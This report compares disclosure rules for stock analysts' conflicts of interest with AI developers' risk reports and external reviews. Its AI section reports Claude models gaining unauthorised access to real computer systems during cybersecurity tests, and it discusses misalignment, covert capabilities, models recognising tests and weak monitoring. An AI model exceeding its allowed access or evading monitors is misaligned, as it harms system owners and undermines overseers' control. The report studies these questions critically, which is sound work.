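# What track-record disclosure by stock analysts teaches about publishing AI evaluation histories

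## Stock analysts, their conflict of interest and how forecasts are judged

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage or investment bank, follows companies, usually in one industry, and publishes forecasts and recommendations on their shares for the firm's clients. The same firm often underwrites those companies' new shares and bonds, which means helping to sell them to investors, and advises the companies on mergers. Favourable research helps the firm win this business, so it has a stake in what the analyst concludes. From 2002, US regulators made analysts disclose such conflicts more fully and separated analysts from the bankers. Until 2010, settlements reached in 2003 and 2004 also required twelve banks to publish their analysts' past forecasts.

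This report compares stock analysts with evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) models because they can both gain from giving favorable assessments. A developer that tests its own model gains from reporting reassuring results because it wants to sell the model. An outside evaluator also gains from reassuring results if it depends on the developer for income or access to the model. Stock analysts worked under similar pressure for decades, and because share prices are public, researchers could check afterwards how biased the forecasts were and whether each new rule changed anything.

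### What an analyst produces

A typical report contains an estimate of the company's future earnings per share, a recommendation such as buy, hold or sell, and often a target price, which is the price the analyst expects the stock to reach by a stated date, usually twelve months ahead. Anyone can later compare an earnings estimate or a target price with the outcome. Recommendations are harder to score because each bank had its own scale. At Merrill Lynch, according to a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, against Henry Blodget, the bank's senior internet analyst, "Buy" meant an expected rise of more than 20%, "Accumulate" a rise of 10 to 20%, "Neutral" anything from a 10% fall to a 10% rise, "Reduce" a fall of 10 to 20% and "Sell" a deeper fall. Lehman Brothers rated stocks relative to the market. According to a consent order from the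 Alabama Securities Commission (2003), one of the state regulators that pursued the banks, a Lehman "Sell" meant that the stock would trail the market by 15 percentage points or more, so a stock could perform as the rating predicted and still rise in a strong year.

Lehman and Merrill rarely used their lowest ratings. Lehman's analysts never rated a domestic company "Sell" in the period the Alabama order covers, and from 1999 to 2001 Blodget never gave an internet stock either of Merrill's two lowest ratings. *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity* (Shorter, 2003), a report to Congress, reports that sell and strong-sell ratings made up 0.9% of all ratings across Wall Street in 2000.

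Analysts' advice still moved prices. Analysts briefed their firm's sales staff on a morning call about two hours before the market opened, and the sales staff then phoned the larger clients. Small customers might learn of a changed opinion only when the printed report arrived by post. Kent Womack, a finance scholar, had found in earlier work that on the day of a new buy recommendation the stock typically rose about 3% and its trading volume doubled, so a company about to sell shares had good reason to care what the analyst wrote.

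### Who pays, and why favourable research is worth money

Investors mostly paid for sell-side research indirectly, through trading commissions that brokerages used to fund their analysts. After the New York Stock Exchange ended fixed commissions in the mid-1970s, price competition cut brokers' earnings, and by the 1990s many firms had turned to investment banking for their profits. Shorter cites a press estimate that banking brought in about 68% of the $28 billion that the top five brokerage firms earned in 2000. Shorter also cites the view of Sallie Krawcheck, who ran a research firm without a banking arm, that investment banks' research departments got about half their funding from banking. At Credit Suisse First Boston, banking revenue doubled from $1.79 billion in 1998 to $3.68 billion in 2000, mostly on technology stocks, according to the Alabama Securities Commission's order on that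 bank.

Much of the money came from initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. A newly listed company is little known and wants analysts to write about it. In surveys of chief executives and finance chiefs who took companies public in the 1990s, about 75% named the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation as key factors in choosing the lead underwriter. Those executives usually could not sell their own shares for six months after the offering, so they cared about the price at the end of that period. The bank hoped to manage the company's next share sale. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, add that the pressure extended to companies that were not yet clients, since a bank might want their business later.

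Individual analysts had a financial incentive to help bring in underwriting, since those who did could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not. Concern for their reputation partly offset this incentive. The magazine *Institutional Investor* polled more than 750 money managers and institutions each year, and research directors consulted the rankings when they set salaries. But the poll also covered written reports and overall service, so an analyst could rank well without forecasting especially well.

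Separating analysts from investment bankers leaves other pressures toward optimism in place. One comes from the brokerage business, as Mehran and Stulz (2006) point out in *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions*. Anyone can act on a buy recommendation, whereas a downgrade mainly prompts trades by people who already own the stock, at least where betting on a fall is expensive. Optimism therefore brings in more commissions. Companies could also cut off a critical analyst's access to management, and fund managers disliked downgrades that lowered the price of stocks they held.

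### What investigators alleged

In *Conflicts of Interest Faced by Brokerage Firms and Their Research Analysts*, Unger (2001), then acting chair of the SEC, gave Congress preliminary results from the agency's examination of nine firms that had underwritten many IPOs. At seven of the nine, bankers had a say in analysts' bonuses. In 308 of 317 IPOs, the underwriter's analysts covered the stock. Of 57 analysts whose holdings the staff reviewed, 16 had bought pre-IPO shares in a company they later covered, and three had traded against their own published advice. No firm reported that bankers could stop a downgrade, though six admitted that analysts sometimes warned bankers of one.

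According to a later SEC complaint, Piper Jaffray signed agreements with at least 16 analysts that paid them between 7 and 15% of the revenue from companies in their sector, including banking fees. Bankers also reviewed analysts on criteria such as being "effective in pitches", the meetings where a bank bids for a company's business. Some pitches included a mock research report, which could signal a good rating without explicitly promising one. In August 2000 the medical technology company TheraSense received a mock report with a proposed rating of "Strong Buy". TheraSense chose Piper Jaffray as lead underwriter, the bank earned about $3.8 million in fees, and its analyst began coverage with a "Strong Buy".

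Investigators could compare Merrill Lynch's published ratings with e-mails. GoTo.com, an internet advertising company, hired the bank to arrange financing in 2000, and the bank prepared to cover its stock. A junior analyst told Blodget that there was no reason to own the stock and it could go lower. A banker preferred to wait until it reached $10 and then start with "neutral" for the coming year and "buy" for the longer term, and Blodget did so in January 2001. When a client asked that day what was interesting about GoTo apart from banking fees, Blodget replied "nothin". Four months later GoTo leaned towards another bank for its next share sale, and within hours Blodget's team had drafted a downgrade. In April 2002 Merrill's chief executive, David Komansky, apologised for analysts' e-mails (CNN/Money, 2002).

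All the banks in the group faced similar allegations. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, lists allegations that bankers evaluated analysts, influenced their pay and swayed decisions to start or continue coverage, and that sales presentations implicitly promised favourable research. The banks settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to the SEC's 2003 fact sheet. Prosecutors also choose the most damaging e-mails, so measuring the problem across ordinary recommendations requires looking at returns.

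### Evidence of bias before the reforms

The standard study is Michaely and Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999). They took 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991, each raising at least $5 million, and searched a database of brokers' daily comments for recommendations made in the first year after each IPO. They found 214 new buy ratings, 112 from analysts at the lead underwriter and 102 from analysts at other firms, and compared each stock's return with that of companies of similar size.

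| Average return relative to companies of similar size | Buy rating from the lead underwriter | Buy rating from another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the rating | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the rating | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from the rating | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend a stock after its price had slipped, which looks like an attempt to prop it up. Investors seem to have trusted them a little less than other analysts at the time, though the gap in the three-day reaction is too small to establish firmly with this sample. The gap after a year is statistically significant, and adjusting for company size, timing and industry reduces it only from 18.4 to 15.5 percentage points.

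To test whether underwriters simply employed worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own underwriting clients with its recommendations of other companies. At 12 of 14 banks, the other companies' stocks did better. If client status made no difference, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would occur less than 1% of the time. The comparison is also evidence against the theory that underwriters forecast their clients better because they know more about them.

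The returns cannot show why underwriters' analysts are too optimistic. A company may pick the bank whose analyst honestly thinks most highly of it, which would make underwriters' analysts too optimistic on average without anyone deliberately inflating a rating. The SEC's complaint against Blodget lends this some support, because it records that Merrill's internet analysts vetoed banking deals when they could not support a favourable rating. Analysts may also grow attached to companies they helped bring to market. Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals whether the cause was deliberate bias from a conflict of interest or honest selection; 26 replied, and 23 of them, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, chose conflict of interest. This was a small opinion poll, but the bankers who chose that answer did so against their own interest. The cause matters for policy because banning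 bankers from setting analysts' pay does nothing about an analyst who sincerely overrates a client, while a published list of past forecasts would expose the errors whatever caused them.

Researchers disagree more about whether these conflicts hurt investors. Mehran and Stulz's 2006 review of the research found no consensus that banking conflicts had systematically hurt customers, partly because customers who know about a conflict can discount the advice. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that conflicted research even helped the market, because it let banks signal good inside news that liability law discouraged them from stating outright. But GAO cites a study of the sanctioned banks' allegedly biased ratings which found that wealth had passed from individual investors to institutions. A private investor who takes an underwriter's "buy" rating at face value is not protected by the professionals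 who discount it.

### Bias, accuracy and informativeness

A forecast can fail in several ways, and a rule that fixes one may not fix the others. For n forecasts, let F be each forecast, A the actual outcome, and Σ the sum over all n.

Bias is the average signed error:

bias = (1/n) × Σ (F − A)

A positive figure for target prices means that the forecasts lean towards optimism. Errors in opposite directions cancel.

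Accuracy concerns the size of the errors, whatever their direction. A common measure is the mean absolute error, where a lower figure means better accuracy:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |F − A|

Informativeness is how much a forecast tells readers that they did not already know. Researchers usually infer it from the price movement on release. Michaely and Womack's formula compounds the stock's daily returns, r, over the trading day before the release, the day itself and the day after, and subtracts the compounded returns, s, of companies of similar size:

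excess return = (1 + r₋₁)(1 + r₀)(1 + r₊₁) − (1 + s₋₁)(1 + s₀)(1 + s₊₁)

If the stock gains 4% over the three days and similar companies gain 1%, the excess return is 3 percentage points. For a downgrade, the excess return is expected to be negative, so the relevant figure is its absolute size.

This last measure can overstate a forecast's quality, because a price moves when investors believe a forecast, whether or not they are right to. The underwriters' buy ratings of 1990 and 1991 lifted prices by 2.7%, but the stocks then lagged, so part of that reaction was misplaced trust. The measure can also understate quality, because a forecast that repeats what everybody already expects may be unbiased and accurate without moving the price.

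Removing bias from forecasts does not necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose two analysts each set a target of 130 for a stock that ends the year at 110. Their average bias is +20 points, and their average absolute error is also 20 points. If a reform led one analyst to lower the target to 90, the errors would be +20 and −20. The average bias would fall to zero, but the average absolute error would still be 20 points. If the reform had instead brought both targets down to 110, both the bias and the absolute error would be zero.

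The general relation uses squared errors:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

The variance measures how widely the errors are scattered around their own average. Removing bias lowers the mean squared error only if the variance rises by less than the squared bias falls. If the actual price is 110, targets of 130 and 130 give a mean squared error of 400, all of it from bias. Targets of 130 and 90 give the same total, but all of it comes from variance. It also matters whose forecasts are averaged. In the second case each analyst missed by 20 points, but a combined figure doesn't show that one was too optimistic and the other too pessimistic.

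Real forecasts also show that analysts can be more optimistic without being less accurate. Michaely and Womack cite a 1995 study by Dugar and Nathan in which affiliated analysts, whose employers did banking business with the company, were more optimistic than others, but their earnings forecasts were on average just as accurate. In other settings, more optimistic research is also less accurate. The JOBS Act of 2012 let underwriters' analysts take a larger part in the IPOs of a class of smaller companies. *Pre-IPO Communications and Analyst Research* uses analysts unaffected by the change, including those with no tie to the underwriters, as a comparison group. According to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Investors lose, insiders win when IPOs involve analysts*, research from analysts more deeply involved in an IPO was more optimistic, less accurate and less informative, and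 investors who bought on it lost more than 3%.

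## The rules imposed on analysts, 2000 to 2025

The first of the new rules applied to the companies that analysts cover. In the 1990s a company could tell favoured analysts its news before the public. Levitt (1998), then chair of the SEC, complained that analysts and institutional investors often heard important news through conference calls or embargoed press releases, and that unusual trading followed before everyone else found out. Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which came into force in October 2000, requires a company that deliberately gives material information to analysts or large investors to release it to the public at the same time. If the company discloses the information by accident, it must publish it promptly.

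After Regulation FD, companies had less to offer friendly analysts, but they could still refuse critics' calls. The rule did not address bankers' influence over analysts' pay. Investment Executive's *Levitt defends fair disclosure rule at SIA conference* reports that Levitt told the securities industry soon afterwards that its self-regulators would probably turn to analysts' own conflicts next.

### Rules for every firm

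The industry first offered voluntary standards. In June 2001 its trade association endorsed a list of best practices under which research departments would not report to bankers. The congressman who chaired that summer's hearings said the list did not go far enough.

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), two self-regulatory organizations that write rules for their member brokerages under the SEC's supervision, issued the binding rules as NASD Rule 2711 and the nearly identical NYSE Rule 472. *Joint Report by NASD and the NYSE On the Operation and Effectiveness* (NASD and NYSE, 2005) describes their history. The SEC approved the first set of rules on 10 May 2002, and most of it took effect on 9 July. It approved a second set on 29 July 2003, one day before a deadline that Congress had set in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its 2002 law on corporate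 fraud.

The 2002 rules barred bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports. Firms could no longer pay an analyst for a specific banking deal or promise favourable research to win one. The 2003 rules kept analysts out of pitches, forbade retaliation against an analyst who criticised a banking client, and required a committee without bankers to approve analysts' pay. That committee had to consider, among other things, how well an analyst's recommendations had matched the stocks' later performance. An April 2005 amendment also barred analysts from road shows, the tours on which a company and its bankers sell an offering to investors.

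Some rules set quiet periods, during which banks could not publish research on a company. After an IPO, the quiet period lasted 40 days for the banks that managed the offering and 25 days for the other underwriters, so that outsiders could value the stock first. Another covered the 15 days before and after the company's insiders became free to sell their shares.

Firms also had to disclose in each report whether they had managed an offering for the company or earned banking fees from it in the past twelve months, and whether they expected or meant to seek such fees in the next three months. They had to state the percentages of covered companies they rated buy, hold and sell, and how many in each group were banking clients. They also had to print a chart of the stock's price, marked with the dates on which the analyst had set or changed a rating or target price. In its July 2003 order, the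 SEC described these charts as showing a firm's "ratings track record".

Regulation AC, for "analyst certification", is an SEC rule that took effect on 14 April 2003. The analyst mainly responsible for a report must certify in it that the views are their own, and must state whether any part of their pay depends on the specific recommendation. Unlike the SRO rules, the regulation covers research on bonds as well as shares. Had it applied in January 2001, Blodget would have had to certify that he believed his GoTo rating. An analyst who overrates a client can still sign truthfully if they believe the rating, because the certificate doesn't cover accuracy.

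Between July 2002 and November 2005, NASD conducted 467 examinations and found 135 violations of Rule 2711 and Regulation AC. It handled 81 of them with letters of caution. It settled 29 enforcement cases under Rule 2711, most of them over missing or inadequate disclosures, including price charts and ratings distributions. Fines ranged from $10,000 to $50,000, far less than Piper Jaffray's fees from TheraSense.

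### Stricter terms for twelve banks

Regulators announced the Global Settlement with ten banks on 28 April 2003, and Judge William Pauley of the federal court in Manhattan approved it on 31 October. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners settled on the same terms in August 2004. Posner, a lawyer who summarised the agreement when it was announced, lists what the first ten banks owed: $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains), $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Blodget and Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, owed another $19 million between them, bringing the total to just over $1.4 billion. The two later banks brought it to $1.5 billion, according to *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement* (Stempel, 2025).

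The rules of conduct are in an attachment to each judgment, the SEC's *Addendum A*. Under the SRO rules, analysts and bankers could talk unless a rule forbade it. Addendum A instead forbade all communication about banking or research except the kinds it listed. A banker who wanted an analyst's view of a proposed deal had to go through research management or have someone from the legal or compliance department present, which was known as chaperoning. The two departments had to work in physically separate spaces. Senior management set the research budget without the bankers, who also had no say in which companies analysts covered.

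Addendum A also required banks to base "a significant portion" of a lead analyst's pay on "quantifiable measures" of the quality and accuracy of their research. A bank could judge accuracy by comparing its analysts' ratings, target prices and earnings forecasts with those of other firms or with a market index, and quality by asking customers and its own sales staff. The text set no formula or minimum share of pay, so banks had a lot of room to choose measures that suited them, although they had to write down their criteria in advance. To meet the pay requirement, banks needed some internal score for each analyst, but they did not have to publish it.

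A committee of the firm's research managers, again with no bankers, had to review every rating change and every material change to a target price, before publication where practicable. It also had to monitor the overall accuracy of the firm's research. The SRO rules had no equivalent.

For five years each bank also had to buy research from at least three independent firms and offer it to customers for free. Salespeople who recommended a stock had to mention that this research existed, and the trade confirmation had to show the independent ratings next to the bank's own. Large institutional customers were excluded unless they asked to be included.

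Each bank had to hire an independent monitor, acceptable to the regulators, to check its compliance. The bank paid the monitor but could not dismiss them without the SEC staff's written approval, and the monitor could not take other work from the bank for three years afterwards. If the bank and the monitor could not agree on a recommendation, the SEC staff decided. The monitor's report went to the bank and the regulators, and the public had no right to see it.

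### What section II.2 made the banks publish

Section II.2 of Addendum A has the title "Transparency of Analysts' Performance". Of all the analyst rules it is the nearest precedent for making AI developers publish a dated record of their tests, because it took away the bank's choice of which past forecasts to show. Within 90 days of the end of each quarter, a sanctioned bank had to post a downloadable file on its website covering the research reports it had issued in that quarter. For each report the file had to give:

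- the company, the date and the names of the analysts who had certified the report under Regulation AC;
- the rating, with the bank's definition of its ratings;
- the target price and the period within which the analyst expected the stock to reach it;
- forecasts of earnings per share for the current quarter, the next quarter and the current full year.

The wording changed before any bank had to comply. Under the original text, in the State of Maine's *Addendum A*, the requirement started with the second quarter of 2004, and the first files would have been due in late September 2004. That month, the court approved amendments that moved the start to the first quarter of 2005 and the first due date to the end of June 2005. The amendments also dropped forecasts for later years, whereas the original had covered every earnings forecast in a report.

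A bank had to publish an item only "if such information is included" in a report, so if an analyst never set a target price, there were no target prices to check. The provision also did not cover most foreign companies, or reports based purely on statistical techniques or on price and trading patterns.

The delay limited how readers could use the files. A report dated 1 January 2005 might not appear in a file until 29 June. By then the company would normally have announced its first-quarter earnings, so a forecast of those earnings was useful only for judging the analyst. A twelve-month target price in the same report would still have about six months left, and anyone who saved the file could later check the target against the share price.

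The banks had to publish raw forecasts but did not have to compare them with the outcomes. To judge an analyst's bias or accuracy, a reader had to download files from up to twelve websites, match each forecast with a later share price or earnings figure, and allow for each bank's own rating scale. Section II.2 required no common file format, created no central archive and set no minimum period for keeping old files online. The SEC's chairman, William Donaldson, expected private companies to turn the data into "report cards" for investors, as Posner notes, but the settlement provided no money for this.

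### The removal of section II.2 in 2010

Under Addendum A, any new rule the SEC approved with the stated aim of superseding one of the terms would replace that term. The parties expected the SEC to agree to changes to any separation or disclosure term still in effect on 1 October 2008, unless it thought the changes were against the public interest. Any change still needed the court's approval.

The banks wrote to the court on 3 August 2009. According to the SEC's *Court Approves Modifications to Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2010), they "strongly believe[d]" that all the remaining operative provisions should be removed. The SEC wanted to keep a number of them, so the banks asked only for specific changes, which the SEC did not oppose. Judge Pauley approved all but one of these changes on 15 March 2010. Section II.2, which had covered roughly five years of forecasts, was removed entirely.

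The official reason for all the deletions was that NASD and NYSE rules addressed the same concerns and gave "comparable protections". That is easier to accept for the deleted ban on analysts joining pitches, which the SRO rules also contained, than for section II.2. In their 2005 report, NASD and the NYSE had matched that section with three disclosures in the SRO rules, which were the definitions of ratings, the ratings distribution and the price chart, but these only partly overlap with it.

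| | Section II.2 | SRO rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Twelve banks | All member firms that published research |
| Where the information appeared | A downloadable file for each quarter | Inside each research report |
| Ratings and target prices | Listed by report, with the analyst's name | Marked on a chart for one company |
| Earnings forecasts | Up to three periods | No requirement |
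| Outcome beside the forecast | No | Yes, the stock's price |
| Summary across companies | No | Percentages of buy, hold and sell ratings |

The price chart lets people reading a recommendation compare a rating with what the stock did next, and it applied to far more firms. But each chart covers only one company. To assemble an analyst's whole record after 2010, an outsider would have had to collect the reports on every company the analyst covered, and the charts would still have left out past earnings forecasts.

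The provisions that survived mostly concerned conduct inside the bank. McGuireWoods, a law firm, lists separate reporting lines, physical separation and the review committees among them, so the banks kept monitoring their analysts' accuracy after they no longer had to publish the forecasts. Judge Pauley refused only one change, which would have let bankers ask analysts about market and industry trends without a chaperone. He found it contrary to the public interest, according to the docket summary in Justia's *S.E.C v. Bear, Stearns & Co* (2010).

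### Rule 2241 and the end of the settlement

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to NASD, replaced Rule 2711 with Rule 2241, which the SEC approved in July 2015. According to the approval order (Federal Register, 2015), FINRA kept most of the old definitions. It also kept the requirements for price charts and ratings distributions. Bankers still cannot review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, but firms have more freedom to design the barriers between banking and research. Firms must also manage any other material conflict that affects research, including those unrelated to banking.

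Rule 2241 gave the sanctioned banks a reason to ask for release. Piper Sandler and Stifel, successors to two of them, went to court in June 2025, and others followed in December. In their view, the chaperone requirement covered harmless contact. Ropes & Gray's *SEC agrees to ease long standing research analyst restrictions on major banks* (2025) gives examples, including a banker listening silently to an analyst's call with a company's management, or telling an analyst that an investor would like an introduction. On 5 December 2025 the SEC (2025) agreed to end all the remaining terms, citing Rule 2241 and the public interest, and the court then approved.

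*Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (Uyeda, 2025), by SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda, gives the fullest case for the decision from inside the agency. Uyeda argues that the settlement's costs helped reduce research on small and medium-sized companies, and that investors in those companies need it most. The timing of the decline since 2004 is weak evidence of how much the settlement contributed, since Uyeda also points to European rules that affected American brokers over the same period.

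Levitt, the former SEC chairman, attacked the decision in the *Wall Street Journal* on 21 December 2025, under the headline "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again". His article defended chaperoning in particular. Soon after the settlement was announced, he had argued in an interview for FRONTLINE's *The Wall Street Fix* that it meant little without a complete separation of research from banking.

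FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied that general rules now served the same purpose for all firms. Rule 2241 covers the remaining sanctioned banks and more than 250 other firms. In *Time to Move On*, Cook also uses Levitt's main example against him. In 2014 an analyst at a firm outside the settlement improperly helped it compete for an IPO. FINRA punished that firm, but it also punished several sanctioned banks for similar conduct over the same offering, so the settlement had not prevented the misconduct.

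The example proves less than Cook suggests. In 2010 the court had removed the settlement's own ban on pitching, so by 2014 the sanctioned banks and their competitors were breaking the same general rule. The case shows that FINRA could punish the conduct, but also that its rule had failed to deter several firms. It offers little evidence about chaperones, who sat in on conversations between analysts and bankers and had no part in an analyst's dealings with a company. Cook adds that no enforcement case since the settlement had relied on its terms, which could mean either that the terms were redundant or that the banks obeyed them.

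Two SEC directors, Jamie Selway and Keith Cassidy, also answered Levitt. Steven Lofchie's *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* summarises their statement that the settlement was a stopgap with a sunset clause, and that Regulation AC and FINRA's rules are broader and easier to enforce. They are right that the rules are broader, but "sunset clause" overstates the terms, because nothing in Addendum A's separation terms expired automatically, and the SEC had used its power to object in 2009. Lofchie, who sides with the directors, makes the stronger point that regulators drew up the settlement in haste, without the public comment or cost-benefit analysis that an ordinary rule receives.

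None of this reopened the question of publishing forecasts, which had been out of the settlement for fifteen years. FINRA may now loosen the general rules too. It held a roundtable on research in January 2026, and its board discussed possible amendments in June (FINRA, 2026). FINRA's agenda of 12 October 2026 still lists the subject as under consultation, with the aim of streamlining the rules as far as statute allows, and shows no filing to amend Rule 2241. That month, the SEC approved a separate change to Rule 2210, which governs brokers' communications with the public. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the change will let brokers show clients projected and targeted returns. It leaves the analyst rules as they were.

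## What AI developers publish about their models' tests

The largest AI developers already publish long accounts of how they test their models, and California law has required some of this disclosure since January 2026. These accounts contain many test results and judgments of risk, but few forecasts that anyone could later mark right or wrong. The sanctioned banks' quarterly files consisted almost entirely of such forecasts.

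### The documents

A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, which is also when it most wants customers. The card describes how the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving users.

A safety framework sets out in advance what a company will do as its models improve. It names capability thresholds, abilities that trigger stronger safeguards or closer study. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies can rewrite these promises. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning, in the policy's third version, its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive,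 Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

A risk report covers a developer's models as a group at a given date. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's February 2026 report again rated the risk "very low". In August the company raised its rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Readers can therefore follow one developer's stated opinion over ten months, but the rating changed only after something had gone wrong, much as an analyst might cut a stock's rating after its price has fallen.

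The definitions also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers comparing it with the February report need to know which thresholds applied to each, just as readers of old stock ratings needed each bank's definition of "Buy".

Outsiders also write some reports. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several companies over the same stated period, a feature of a good track record that developers' own documents often lack.

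Developers also disclose some incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's system had left the models online. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some tests with internet access. In August, staff assembling files for METR found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

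The fourth case complicates comparing risk judgments with outcomes. When Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February, one of its models had already broken into someone's system, but the company did not find out until August. The break-in was not a catastrophe, so it does not refute the rating. But evidence of the same kind later led Anthropic to raise the rating, and a record closed in the spring would have omitted the break-in.

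### One risk report, statement by statement

The August report runs to 186 pages. The examples below show how differently its statements would fare if somebody went back to check them.

| Statement in the report | Kind of statement | What could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of the automated monitoring of Claude's work inside Anthropic | Test results | Repeating the evaluations |
| AI speeds up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Estimate of a quantity | A better measurement |
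| Models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" | Judgment about the present | Discovery of a hidden ability in the same models |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | Judgment of risk | No single event |
| Catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated" | Conditional prediction | A serious attempt that the safeguards fail to stop |

The estimate of research speed is the easiest to check because it contains a number. The number matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with the pace before AI sped it up, as the point where AI that improves AI may start to become a problem.

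Judgments of risk are harder to check. The headings of the report's main claims use terms ranging from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely", with no probabilities or dates. A reader would expect nothing terrible to happen by next August whether the true risk was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, so an uneventful year would do little to show which estimate was closer. The conditional prediction in the last row can be tested only if a model first tries to do serious damage.

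Another difficulty is how Anthropic combines its evidence. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" because of four claims, which are based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models and its assessment of their alignment. Each claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts with even odds and that each argument cuts the odds to a third. Four independent arguments bring the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four instead rest on one assumption, such as that a misaligned model would show signs of misalignment in testing, together they may be little stronger than a single argument, which would leave the probability near 25%. The report's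 limitations section gives a reason to doubt that assumption, which is that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### METR's reviews of the reports

METR has read Anthropic's reports more closely than the public can. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests since the model's release supported it, as did the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field.

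The reviewers came close to using a track record when they compared a dated judgment with later evidence. If they had scored only the outcome, they would have marked Anthropic's conclusion as right so far, and nobody would have learned that the survey behind it was weak.

The October 2026 review dealt with Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree, mainly because they judged that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

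They also had the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement, because a "low" rating that depends on what models cannot yet do goes out of date as models improve. Anthropic was already using an unreleased model more capable than the ones it sold. Researchers who score a stock rating can adjust for a rise in the overall market. Nobody has an equivalent adjustment for AI risk reports, so for now, months without incidents are weak evidence that a developer's safeguards work.

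Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report and did it before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method after hearing from the company, but changed no conclusions. The publication of such a critical review is some evidence that Anthropic's veto power did not soften it.

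A further review in November examined how much AI had sped up research. Anthropic had told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. It was less certain in the private version of its report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

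The public sentence could have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But it was less informative than the private one, because it didn't show how close the figure was to two or how unsure the company was. In the monitoring examples, the missing material was also the less reassuring part. Two cases from one company don't establish a pattern, and Anthropic has a motive, confidentiality, that is unrelated to making itself look good. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and said that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. A regulator who wanted published track records would meet this objection early. Stock analysts could hardly have raised it about old target prices, which their clients had already seen.

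Reports also change after publication. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and described how its two reviews differed. An outsider who found only the later version would not know what Anthropic first claimed.

### What the law requires

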